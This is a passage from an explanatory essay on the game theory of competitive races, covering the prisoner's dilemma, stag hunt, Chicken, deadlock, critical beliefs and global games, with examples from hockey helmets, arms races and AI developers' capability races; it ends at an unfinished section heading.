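# Leaving a competitive race together: stag hunts, conditional commitments and agreement without trust

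## What is a competitive race, and what would it mean to leave it together?

A competitive race is a contest in which each party keeps spending or taking risks to get or stay ahead, and all of them lose something by doing so. A party can be any decision-maker, such as a state, a firm or a person. States run arms races, and firms match each other's advertising budgets or rush a new technology to market because a rival might get there first. Theorists study these races because the parties may all prefer that everyone stop, and still keep racing. They mostly use tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

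Ice hockey used to have a small race of this kind. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a Newsweek report from 1969, the year Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players still skated without helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them less efficient and put them at a disadvantage, others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour such a rule when they vote by secret ballot.

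Suppose the players who worried about efficiency were right. Then each man takes off his helmet for a slight edge, his opponents do the same, and the edges cancel, leaving everyone with a greater risk of head injury.

### Four outcomes and what they are worth

Each party in a race can either stop or race. Stopping can mean a pause, a freeze or a cap, and for a hockey player it means putting the helmet on. With two parties, A and B, there are four possible outcomes. A payoff is how good an outcome is for a party by its own standards. Payoffs need not be selfish. A government that cares only about world peace has them too, and can get stuck in the same ways. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

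| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

The letters are conventional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains what they stand for. In the top left cell both parties stop and each gets R, the "reward". In the bottom right cell both race and each gets P, the "punishment". In the bottom left cell A races and gets T, the "temptation", while B stops and gets S, the "sucker" payoff. The top right cell reverses their roles. For now only the order of the four payoffs matters, and the table assumes that both parties rank them alike.

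People who have never heard of game theory sometimes fill in a table like this. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, if Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost (T). If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain (P). The memorandum's author recommended building. He never considered the case in which neither country built (R), which is easy to overlook in the middle of a race. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

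A choice is *dominant* if it is better for a party whatever the other does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

### The four games

A's best choice depends on two comparisons: T with R if B is going to stop, and P with S if B is going to race. Races differ mainly in which payoff is larger in each comparison.

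In **the prisoner's dilemma** (T > R > P > S), racing is dominant for each party, yet both prefer R to P. The prediction is that both race and both regret it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1. If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping; if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells. Each does better to confess whatever his accomplice does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with the game. They were among the mathematicians the Rand Corporation recruited after the Second World War to think about military strategy, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker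 added the prisoners later, for an audience of psychologists.

In a **stag hunt** (R > T and P > S, with R > P), A wants to stop if B stops and to race if B races. There are two equilibria, one in which both stop and one in which both race, and the prediction is that each party does whatever it expects the other to do. Rousseau tells the story in his *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of men set out to catch a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it without scruple, and his companions lose the deer.

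Rousseau does not say how much a hare or a share of the stag is worth, but Skyrms supplies numbers. A man who hunts hare gets 3 whatever anyone else does. Two men who hunt the stag together get 4 each, and a man who hunts it alone gets nothing. Neither man is tempted to exploit a partner who stays, because leaving would get him 3 instead of 4. A hunter leaves because he thinks the other man may leave. The payoffs determine how sure he must be of his partner for staying to be the better choice.

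In **Chicken** (T > R > S > P), as it is usually told, two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. A race is a game of Chicken when racing each other is so ruinous that each party would rather lose than have both continue. Each then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the predicted outcome is that one stops while the other races. But each would prefer to be the one who races, and if both hold out for that, they get the worst outcome for both.

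In **Deadlock** (T > P > R > S), racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both parties also prefer racing together to stopping together. We should therefore expect both to race without regret, and neither to want to negotiate an exit. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes especially hard when pressure from a military-industrial complex leads a state to value arms for their own sake. Enough of that pressure turns an arms race into deadlock.

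These four are not the only possible games. Schelling counts twelve symmetrical two-party games if no two payoffs tie, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, refers readers to a 1966 taxonomy by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer for the full classification. In some of the twelve, stopping is dominant, so there is no race to explain.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a hockey player is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in either game he may skate without a helmet and vote for a rule requiring one. A player who believes that going without a helmet gives him an edge, whatever his opponents wear, is in a prisoner's dilemma. The player who told Newsweek that he went without one because the others did sounds more like a stag hunter, since he may well have worn a helmet gladly if the rest of the league had.

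### Two things called distrust

In the prisoner's dilemma, a party that knew for certain that its rival would stop would still race, because T is greater than R. Distrust therefore doesn't explain why rivals keep racing in that game. It can explain it in the stag hunt, where the word "distrust" covers two different doubts.

One is doubt about what the other party wants. Suppose A is a stag hunter and would gladly stop alongside B, but B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A will race too, since P is better for A than S, and both end up worse off than if they had stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a dilemma in its own right, in which racing needs to be dominant for only one party. A's suspicion that B has such payoffs can have the same effect if it is strong enough.

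The other is doubt about what the other party will *do*, even when its wishes are known. Everyone in Rousseau's hunt wants the deer most, and they may all know this about each other. Jervis gives three reasons a hunter might still expect a companion to give up the deer. The companion might misunderstand the situation, might fail to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or might fear that someone else in the group is unreliable, which is enough to make him unreliable too. Voicing any of these suspicions makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to expect the doubter to leave.

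This doubt about conduct has a long history in the theory of nuclear war. One part of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) is titled "Surprise Attack: A Study in Mutual Distrust". One of his illustrations, reproduced in Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, is a duel. If both duellists were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by firing early, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would. Without that assurance, a duellist who wishes his opponent no harm may still fire first because he thinks his opponent may be about to do the same.

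The two doubts need different remedies. Evidence that B wants peace answers the first but does little for the second, because A may already believe that B wants peace and still worry that B will panic or blunder, or that B is worried about A.

Between states the doubts tend to be hard to separate, and Jervis gives two reasons. The first is that leaders may change their minds or lose office, and they cannot bind their successors, so even perfect knowledge of what a rival wants now leaves open what it will want later. The second is the *security dilemma*: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy also threatened every country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw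 a weapon aimed at them. They often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British fleet, as the Germans knew well. So a rival cannot easily infer a state's wishes from its weapons, since a frightened state and an ambitious one may buy the same ships.

The philosopher Skyrms, who came to the stag hunt from social contract theory, thought philosophers had paid most of their attention to the prisoner's dilemma and too little to the stag hunt. He argues that rational hunters can get the deer, but that they need "a measure of trust". Trust here could mean any confidence that the other hunter will stay at his post. A narrower meaning is more useful for agreements between rivals: confidence, not based on checking, penalties or the other party's visible self-interest, that the other party will stop. In this narrow sense, a hunter who can see his companion at his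 post does not need to trust him.

### Leaving together

A *joint exit* is an arrangement in which all the parties, or enough of them, stop, and whether each one stops depends on whether the others do. Races also end in other ways.

A party can stop alone and take S. After Green's injury, his teammate Don Awrey said he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said. Schelling adds that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he did not wear one. Stopping alone might help end the race if others follow, but the race continues if they don't.

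A race can also end with one party winning. If Britain had built its railway and Russia had given up, their race would have ended with Britain at T and Russia at S. Neither would have had to agree to anything, and Russia would have had strong reason to start again when it could.

Alternatively, an authority above the parties can impose a rule, which is what the bareheaded player wanted from his league. Such a rule can also change the payoffs. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Jervis starts from the fact that states have no authority above them that can make and enforce international law, and much of the difficulty of arms control follows from that. An imposed rule is harder to distinguish from a joint exit when the parties set up the authority themselves.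 The sensible test is probably whether the rule could bind a party that never consented. By that test, a league that orders helmets whatever the players think has imposed a rule, while players who sign a pledge that takes effect only when every team has signed have made a joint exit.

For races with many parties, Schelling defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by stopping together than if nobody stopped, even while everyone else races on. The outsiders do better still, and the members may resent them for it. If whalers want a lighthouse, for example, a modest number of them can share the cost and come out ahead no matter how many others use the light for free. Restraint in whaling itself is harder, because if enough ships hunt without limit, the ships that hold back will be no better off for it, however many they are. When *k* equals the whole population, a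 single holdout leaves those who stop no better off than if nobody had stopped.

Leaving a race together is good for the parties, but not necessarily for everyone else. Schelling points out that the people trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma may be conspirators organising a monopoly or racketeers enforcing a code of silence. Rival shops that agree to stop undercutting each other have left a race together, but their customers pay higher prices.

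How parties can leave a race together depends on which game they are in. Schelling distinguishes better outcomes that hold by themselves, once the parties reach them or confidently expect them, from those that do not. In a stag hunt, stopping together holds by itself because a party that expects the others to stop has no wish to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would start racing again at once, so keeping everyone stopped takes coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make each party's choice conditional on everyone else's. Firms can sometimes take a contract to court, but rival states mostly have no court that could compel them and no central power to decide for them. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they therefore have to make each state's choice to stop conditional on the others' choices.

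## Is a given race a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or something else?

Two races of the same kind can differ in how T compares with R, and P with S. An arms race, for example, can be any of the four games, depending on how much a lead is worth, how bad it is to fall behind and how much danger the race creates. A small model with invented numbers shows how the game changes when one of these quantities changes.

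### One race, several games

Two parties are racing to build something, perhaps a weapon or a new technology. If both stop, each gets 0. A party that races alone gains 4 from its lead, and the party it leaves behind loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead, so neither gains the 4 or loses the 6. Racing also lowers a party's payoff by 1, whatever the other party does.

The race may also end in a disaster that costs each party L, and a party that has stopped suffers it too. The chance of disaster is 0.1 if one party races and 0.2 if both do. On average the risk costs each party that chance times L, so the payoffs are:

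- T = 4 − 1 − 0.1L = 3 − 0.1L
- R = 0
- P = −1 − 0.2L
- S = −6 − 0.1L

Only L is still open. Three values of it give three different games.

| L | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 60 | −3 | 0 | −13 | −12 | Stopping is dominant |

At L = 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, though both parties would rather stop together than race together. At L = 40, a lone racer ends up at −1, so a party that expects its rival to stop prefers to stop as well. If it expects the rival to race, it races too, because −9 is slightly better than −10. At L = 60, stopping is better whatever the rival does, so two parties who understand their payoffs would not race.

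The game changes at L = 30 and again at L = 50. If the rival stops, racing brings a party a net 3 (the gain of 4 minus the cost of 1) but adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.1L. Racing is therefore better than stopping only while L is below 30. If the rival races, racing saves the party from losing 6, again at a cost of 1. With a net benefit of 5 and the same added risk, racing is better than stopping only while L is below 50.

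When L is between 30 and 50, then, a party would not race to get ahead but would race to avoid being left behind. This range exists because a party loses more by falling behind than it gains by leading. If the party left behind lost 4 instead of 6, a party would stop racing for either reason at L = 30. As the danger grew, the game would then change from a prisoner's dilemma to no race, without becoming a stag hunt in between.

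L always appears multiplied by a chance, so doubling both chances has the same effect as doubling L. A party can therefore move from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt because it comes to think a disaster would be worse or is more likely.

A race is Chicken only if the second racer adds much more danger than the first, as when two armies on alert could provoke each other into attacking. Suppose the chance of disaster when both race is 0.3 instead of 0.2, and L = 28. Then T = 0.2, R = 0, S = −8.8 and P = −9.4. Each party slightly prefers racing to stopping if its rival stops, but would rather stop and lose if its rival races. With these chances, the race is Chicken when L is between 25 and 30. Below 25 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 30 stopping is dominant, so no value of L makes it a stag hunt.

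Deadlock requires racing to be worth something even when both parties do it. Suppose racing earns 2 in itself instead of costing 1, perhaps because the technology sells, and L = 5. Then T = 5.5, P = 1, R = 0 and S = −6.5, and both parties prefer the race to a joint stop. Once L rises above 10, the danger outweighs the earnings, and the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two parties need not have the same L. Suppose A would lose 40 in a disaster and B only 10, with the original chances. B races whatever A does. A would stop if B did, but since B won't, A races too. A gets −9 and B gets −3, when both would have got 0 by stopping. Convincing one party that the danger is grave is not enough to end this race, even if that party has the most to lose.

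### A race that unfolds over time

In the model so far, each party decides only once whether to stop. But in many races a party can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh analyse such a race between two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), with AI developers as their main example.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed. Its capability is its total progress so far, so a pause leaves its capability unchanged. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold could represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, there is a risk at every moment, and the risk grows (or at least never falls) with the firm's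 distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The results depend heavily on the other assumptions. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, profits rise when both firms advance together. Development costs nothing. Neither firm can speed up safety, and a firm that has overshot the threshold stays dangerous, even if it pauses, until the threshold catches up. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Each sees the other's capability immediately, and both know exactly where the danger begins, though real rivals may not.

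Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour and ask when each is an equilibrium from any starting position, if the firms look only at current positions and ignore how they got there. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually waits for it, unless the leader does better by racing on for good. Once level, the two firms advance at the speed of the threshold, or pause if they are somewhat above it.

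Which game a race is depends on how its risk compares with two cutoffs. Because the risk changes as the race goes on, the comparison uses a single number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant risk that would make racing forever, starting from the threshold, worth the same as it is under the real, changing risk.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Two firms' profits grow at rate α − β when they race together and at only *g* times that rate when they pace together, so the cutoff is the extra growth from joint racing. If the effective hazard is below the cutoff, both firms find the extra growth worth the danger, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps two firms that start level on the threshold pacing forever.

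The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. Above this cutoff, a firm with a small lead would rather stay on the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and racing forever no longer is.

When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of profit a firm earns at the start, pacing together forever is worth 0.4 by the paper's formula, and racing together is worth about 0.345. Against a rival that never slows down, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival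 has caught up, so it races. This is very close to a stag hunt, since both firms would do better if both paced.

The region of low risk is a deadlock. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that only racing survives, but both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Racing may still be much worse for people outside the firms, whose losses the firms don't count. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted any of those losses.

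The prisoner's dilemma is missing because each firm is assumed to see immediately what the other is doing. A firm that breaks away cannot build a lead before its rival responds, so it can hardly obtain the temptation payoff T. Fudenberg and Koh make this precise for strategies that can depend on the whole history. As long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms that start level on the threshold can keep pacing forever if and only if each does better from joint pacing than from joint racing at every point. The plan that sustains this is for both to pace, and for both to race forever if either deviates.

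These results are narrower than the names of the regions suggest. In the high-risk region, only the pattern of racing forever is ruled out, and a leader that starts above the threshold may still race further ahead before it pauses. If safety is far enough behind, the firms race even under the pacing pattern, because waiting would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime. Between the cutoffs, if the firms are patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both get a higher payoff than from pacing.

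Pacing is an equilibrium in more cases, and racing in fewer, when safety advances faster, when the risk is higher at every distance above the threshold, or when the firms are more patient. Patience matters because the worst risks of a race come late, and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the risk were the same at every distance, patience would not change the cutoffs or which side of them the firms are on. Faster safety makes a race less dangerous, which favours racing, but it also lets firms that pace grow nearly as fast as firms that race. The second effect is larger under the paper's assumption that risk does not rise more and more steeply with distance. But if risk rises in proportion to distance, racing is still an equilibrium at some level of risk, however close the threshold's speed comes to the firms' top speed.

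The two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)β apart, so the range in which both racing and pacing can last is wider when each firm's progress hurts its rival more. Similarly, the simple model was a stag hunt only if falling behind hurt more than leading helped.

In another version of the model, the firms can hide their work. A firm deploys what it develops after a fixed lag, and the work is invisible, earns no profit and causes no risk until then. A firm can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and races too, the cheat has a lead equal to the lag times (1 − *g*), which the rival can never close because both firms have the same top speed.

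When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails at any lag. When it is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can last at any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, assuming the risk always stays below the upper cutoff. If the risk is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers are those of the example, pacing is again worth 0.4. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. With a lag of 0.25, the paper's formula puts the value of secret racing at about 0.377, so pacing lasts. With a lag of 1, secret racing is worth about 0.410, and pacing collapses. The longest lag at which pacing lasts is about 0.61.

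Past that limit the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pace together than race together, but each would race if it expected the other to pace. The only change is how long it takes to see what the other firm is doing; the technology, the profits and the danger are the same. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

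Joint racing, on the other hand, is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the risk is very high. This test is weaker because it covers only departures from racing at the start, when the two firms are level. If one firm slows down then while its rival races, the danger does not fall, because the rival's capability alone determines how far the race has outrun safety.

This version assumes that undeployed work carries no risk, so a firm cannot cause an accident with something it has built but not yet released. That assumption probably matters a great deal. If unreleased work could cause accidents, secret racing would endanger both firms earlier, and the cheating firm would know about the danger before its rival did.

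### Payoffs as the parties believe them to be

Both models assume that each party knows the other's payoffs, but rivals act on beliefs that can be wrong. In the simple model, the race is a stag hunt if both parties have L = 40. But if each believes the other has L = 10, each expects the other to race no matter what, and races too because it prefers −9 to −10. Each then sees the other race, which fits its mistaken belief.

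Before 1985, researchers mostly modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both superpowers share one table of payoffs. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Plous surveyed the United States Senate and a group of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed what the two governments had declared. The surveys suggested that the two sides had different tables in mind, and that both were wrong.

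Plous called this a *perceptual dilemma*. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993) gives three conditions for it. Each side prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, each wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes the other would most like to arm alone. In payoffs, R is the best outcome for both and S the worst, but each thinks the other's best is T. Two parties with L = 40 who each believe the other has L = 10 meet all three conditions.

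The 1993 article adds surveys in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what Soviet and American leaders preferred. Plous takes their answers as further support for the perceptual dilemma. On Plous's account, the two sides' preferences did resemble a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. If so, the game changed during the race, and no one could have told when by counting warheads.

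These surveys are suggestive at best. The people who answered on behalf of the Soviet elite may have misjudged it, and Australian and Israeli politicians could report only how the superpowers looked from outside. Senators who said they would most like both sides to disarm may have meant it, but hardly any politician would tell a researcher the opposite.

Statements of peaceful intent are hard to judge, even for readers who try. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* reports an experiment in which people read excerpts from speeches by leaders in past conflicts. Half the leaders were attackers who wanted to change the existing order, and half were defenders who did not. The readers had an incentive to answer correctly, but they recognised only 46% of the attackers, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 69% of the defenders, because they tended to take any leader for a defender.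 Plous describes the opposite mistake, where each side takes a defender for an aggressor, but in both cases the words did little to reveal the payoffs. The readers were probably more generous than a rival government would be.

Experimental evidence suggests that beliefs about a rival's interests affect what people do. *War or Peace?* reports two experiments on pre-emptive strikes against citizens of rival countries. People struck first more readily when they saw the relationship between the two powers as zero-sum, and they did so mostly in defence. The paper's explanation is that people with this view expect more aggression from the other side. The participants were individuals, not governments with staffs and intelligence services, but they reasoned like a player in a stag hunt who mistakes the other player for one who would defect regardless.

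### Can any story be made to fit any game?

If changing one unobservable number turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a sceptic has some reason to suspect that analysts choose the game they like and fit the story to it. *The dynamic framework of decision-making* (2018) splits the Cuban missile crisis into a chain of games. In its account, the choice between seeking a diplomatic solution and keeping up the pressure is a stag hunt. So is the choice at the blockade line, where Soviet ships could break through or hold back and American ships could confront them or not. Another step is a game of Chicken. A crisis involves many decisions, so it may well contain several games, but a reader who disagreed with one of the labels would struggle to show that it was wrong.

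Writers on AI disagree in the same way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a race to superintelligence the payoffs of a stag hunt.

One of the *GT-HarmBench* scenarios could change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt with almost no change to its story. A defence minister is negotiating with a rival state over a limit on drones that can kill without human confirmation. If both sides accept the limit, they keep rough parity and lower the risk of accidental escalation. If his country presses on alone, it gains a decisive edge. If both press on, both are worse off than under the limit, but less vulnerable than if only the rival pressed on. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs rank the edge above parity. But the minister also mentions that his parliament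 and the public fear unleashing a technology that nobody can control. If that fear had more weight, as it would with a larger L, pressing on alone would be worse than parity and the scenario would be a stag hunt.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate for the problem scholars use them to study, how much conflict comes from the lack of a world authority. It calls for better models of how states could enforce agreements without one. The result on hidden capabilities supports part of this criticism, because the game there depended on how soon a rival could find out and respond, and a four-cell table doesn't include that timing.

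But the sceptic goes too far in saying that any game will fit. Once an analyst has fixed some of the numbers, only some games are still possible. With chances of disaster of 0.1 and 0.2, the simple model is not Chicken for any value of L, and it is a stag hunt only when L is between 30 and 50. Someone who calls a race a stag hunt is therefore making claims about gains, losses and risks, which others can dispute one at a time.

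The games also differ in how a party would behave in situations that sometimes arise. The table shows what a party in each game would do if it were certain of its rival's choice, and whether it would give up a race already under way for a joint stop enforced by an outsider.

| Game | Sure that the rival will stop | Sure that the rival will race | Offered an enforced joint stop |
|---|---|---|---|
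| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Accepts |
| Stag hunt | Stops | Races | Accepts |
| Chicken | Races | Stops | Accepts |
| Deadlock | Races | Races | Refuses |

In a race, one can usually observe only how each party acts when it expects its rival to continue. If both keep racing under that expectation, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock, and only Chicken looks unlikely. If a party rejects a joint stop that it had no reason to think its rival could evade, that suggests deadlock. Distinguishing a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt requires knowing what a party does when it is confident that its rival has stopped, and that situation may never arise in a long race.

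A party's internal papers can help, because they may rank outcomes that never happened. The 1903 British railway memorandum that Jervis cites makes deadlock unlikely, since a country that thought it a waste of money for both sides to build would presumably have preferred that neither did. But its author never considered that outcome, so we can't tell from the memorandum whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

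Researchers can also avoid choosing a game to fit the result by assigning the game before they look at the result. *Success and Failure of Parliamentary Motions* sorts motions into four games by the structure of the problem each motion describes, and ranks the games by how hard they are to solve. If motions in the supposedly easy games failed as often as the others, the sorting would not help explain why motions succeed or fail. For crises between states, Oye points to *Conflict Among Nations*, a 1977 book by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing that reinterprets crisis bargaining in terms of payoff structures.

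The most direct evidence comes from changing what one party does and watching how the other responds. In a laboratory experiment reported in a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) had some subjects play a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, each against one of two strategies. One strategy matched what the subject did throughout. The other cooperated unconditionally for a period before it began matching. Against matching alone, subjects in both games remained competitive in their play, attitudes and emotions, so an observer could not have told the games apart. When the strategy cooperated first, subjects cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

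In the laboratory, the experimenter knew which game each subject was in. An observer of a real race has to infer the game from how a rival responds when the other side slows down, which is less certain. A rival that slows down too may still have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma but fear what will happen later if it keeps racing. A rival that keeps racing may want the lead, or it may have the payoffs of a stag hunt but not yet believe that the other side has stopped.

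## Why do races go on when every party would rather stop?

A race that is a stag hunt can continue even if no party wants to cheat and all of them know it. Whether it does depends on how confident each party must be in the others before stopping becomes its better choice.

### How sure a party has to be

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will stop. If A stops, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If A races, it gets T or P with the same probabilities. Stopping is better on average when

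p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

Here R − T is what A gains by stopping if B stops, and P − S is what A loses by stopping if B races. The two sides are equal when p is at the *critical belief*, written p*:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

A party should stop if it is more confident than this that the other will stop too, and race if it is less confident. With Skyrms's numbers for Rousseau's hunt, P − S is 3 and R − T is 1, so a hunter should stay at his post only if he is at least 75% sure that his companion will do the same.

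The invented race in the previous section, where each party would lose L in a disaster, is a stag hunt when L is between 30 and 50. The critical belief varies greatly within that range.

| L | T | R | P | S | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −0.5 | 0 | −8 | −9.5 | 0.75 |
| 40 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −10 | 0.5 |
| 45 | −1.5 | 0 | −10 | −10.5 | 0.25 |

The formula does not include the difference between R and P. At L = 35, each party would be 8 better off if both stopped than if both raced, yet each still needs to be 75% sure that the other will stop. If P and S both fell by another 100, the race would be much worse, but the critical belief would still be 0.75. Persuading the parties that their race is terrible for everyone therefore doesn't change the critical belief unless it also changes what a party gains or loses by its own choice. In this model, a larger L does change that gain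 or loss, because each racer adds to the danger.

### The better outcome and the safer one

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if every party does better in it than in the other. Stopping together is payoff dominant at all three values of L. In a symmetric two-party stag hunt, an equilibrium is *risk dominant* if its action is the better one for a party that thinks its rival equally likely to stop or race. Stopping is therefore risk dominant when the critical belief is below 0.5, as at L = 45, racing is when it is above 0.5, as at L = 35, and neither is when it equals 0.5, as at L = 40.

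Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, give a pair of games that shows how the two standards differ. In both games, two people who hunt stag together get 1 each, two who hunt hare get 0 each, and a person who hunts hare while the other hunts stag loses 1. Someone who hunts stag alone loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second. Payoff dominance recommends stag in both. But the critical belief is one third in the first game and about 98% in the second, where even a 3% chance that the other person will hunt hare is reason enough to hunt hare.

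Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when the two standards conflict. Anyone who prefers risk dominance has to explain why a party should start by assuming even odds that its rival will stop. That makes some sense for strangers who know nothing about each other, but parties already in a race have evidence, and most of it is discouraging. At L = 45 stopping is risk dominant, but a party that has watched its rival race for ten years may well put the chance that the rival will stop below 25%.

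### A little doubt about the danger

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome even when the parties reason perfectly. Their argument assumes that each party has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs instead of exact knowledge, and it works in the invented race as follows.

Neither party knows L. Each makes a private estimate that can be off by up to 1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Before making their estimates, both consider all values of L over a wide range equally likely. The range includes values below 30, where racing is better whatever the other party does, and values above 50, where stopping is. Stopping earns A 0.1L − 3 more than racing if B stops, and 5 − 0.1L less if B races. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, it therefore expects to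 gain 0.1L − 5 + 2p by stopping, using its estimate for L.

If A's estimate is below 30, A races, even if it is certain that B will stop. B does the same.

Now suppose A's estimate is exactly 30. B's estimate is as likely to be below 30 as above, and B races if it is below. The chance that B stops is therefore at most one half, so A's average gain from stopping is at most 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, and A races.

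If A's estimate is a little above 30, there is still a fair chance that B's is below 30. A therefore races at any estimate up to about 31.3, even if it assumes that B stops whenever B's estimate is above 30. B can work this out, and A can work out B's reasoning, so both race at any estimate below 31.3. But then a party whose estimate is exactly 31.3 sees at most an even chance that its rival stops, so it races too. Each round of reasoning raises the limit, L, below which both race, until a party whose estimate is exactly L, with an even chance that its rival stops, does equally well by racing or stopping. That happens when 0.1L − 5 + 1 = 0, or L = 40.

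The same reasoning works downwards from 50, where a party stops regardless of what its rival does, and also ends at 40. Each party therefore races if its estimate is below 40 and stops if it is above 40, which is the risk-dominant choice in both cases.

If the true L is 35, both estimates are between 34 and 36. Each party knows the race is a stag hunt and knows that the other knows it, but they race anyway and lose 8 each. A party with an estimate of 35 has to allow for a rival whose estimate is 33. That rival would have to allow for an estimate of 31, and a party at 31 would have to allow for a rival at 29, who would certainly race. Better measurement doesn't help, because smaller errors only make this chain of reasoning longer. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant outcome is the only one left as the errors shrink towards zero.

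The errors still leave only one outcome when there are more players and more choices, but Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed that this outcome may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed.

The argument also requires more steps of reasoning than most people would follow. In the example, it takes six rounds of "A knows that B knows" to show that a party with an estimate of 35 has to race. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, nevertheless describes the experimental support for the approach as strong. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* gives it less support. The experiment compared people who were privately unsure about the payoffs with people who were unsure how many others were playing. Uncertainty about payoffs affected behaviour less and left it further from the theoretical prediction.

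### Mistakes in a population

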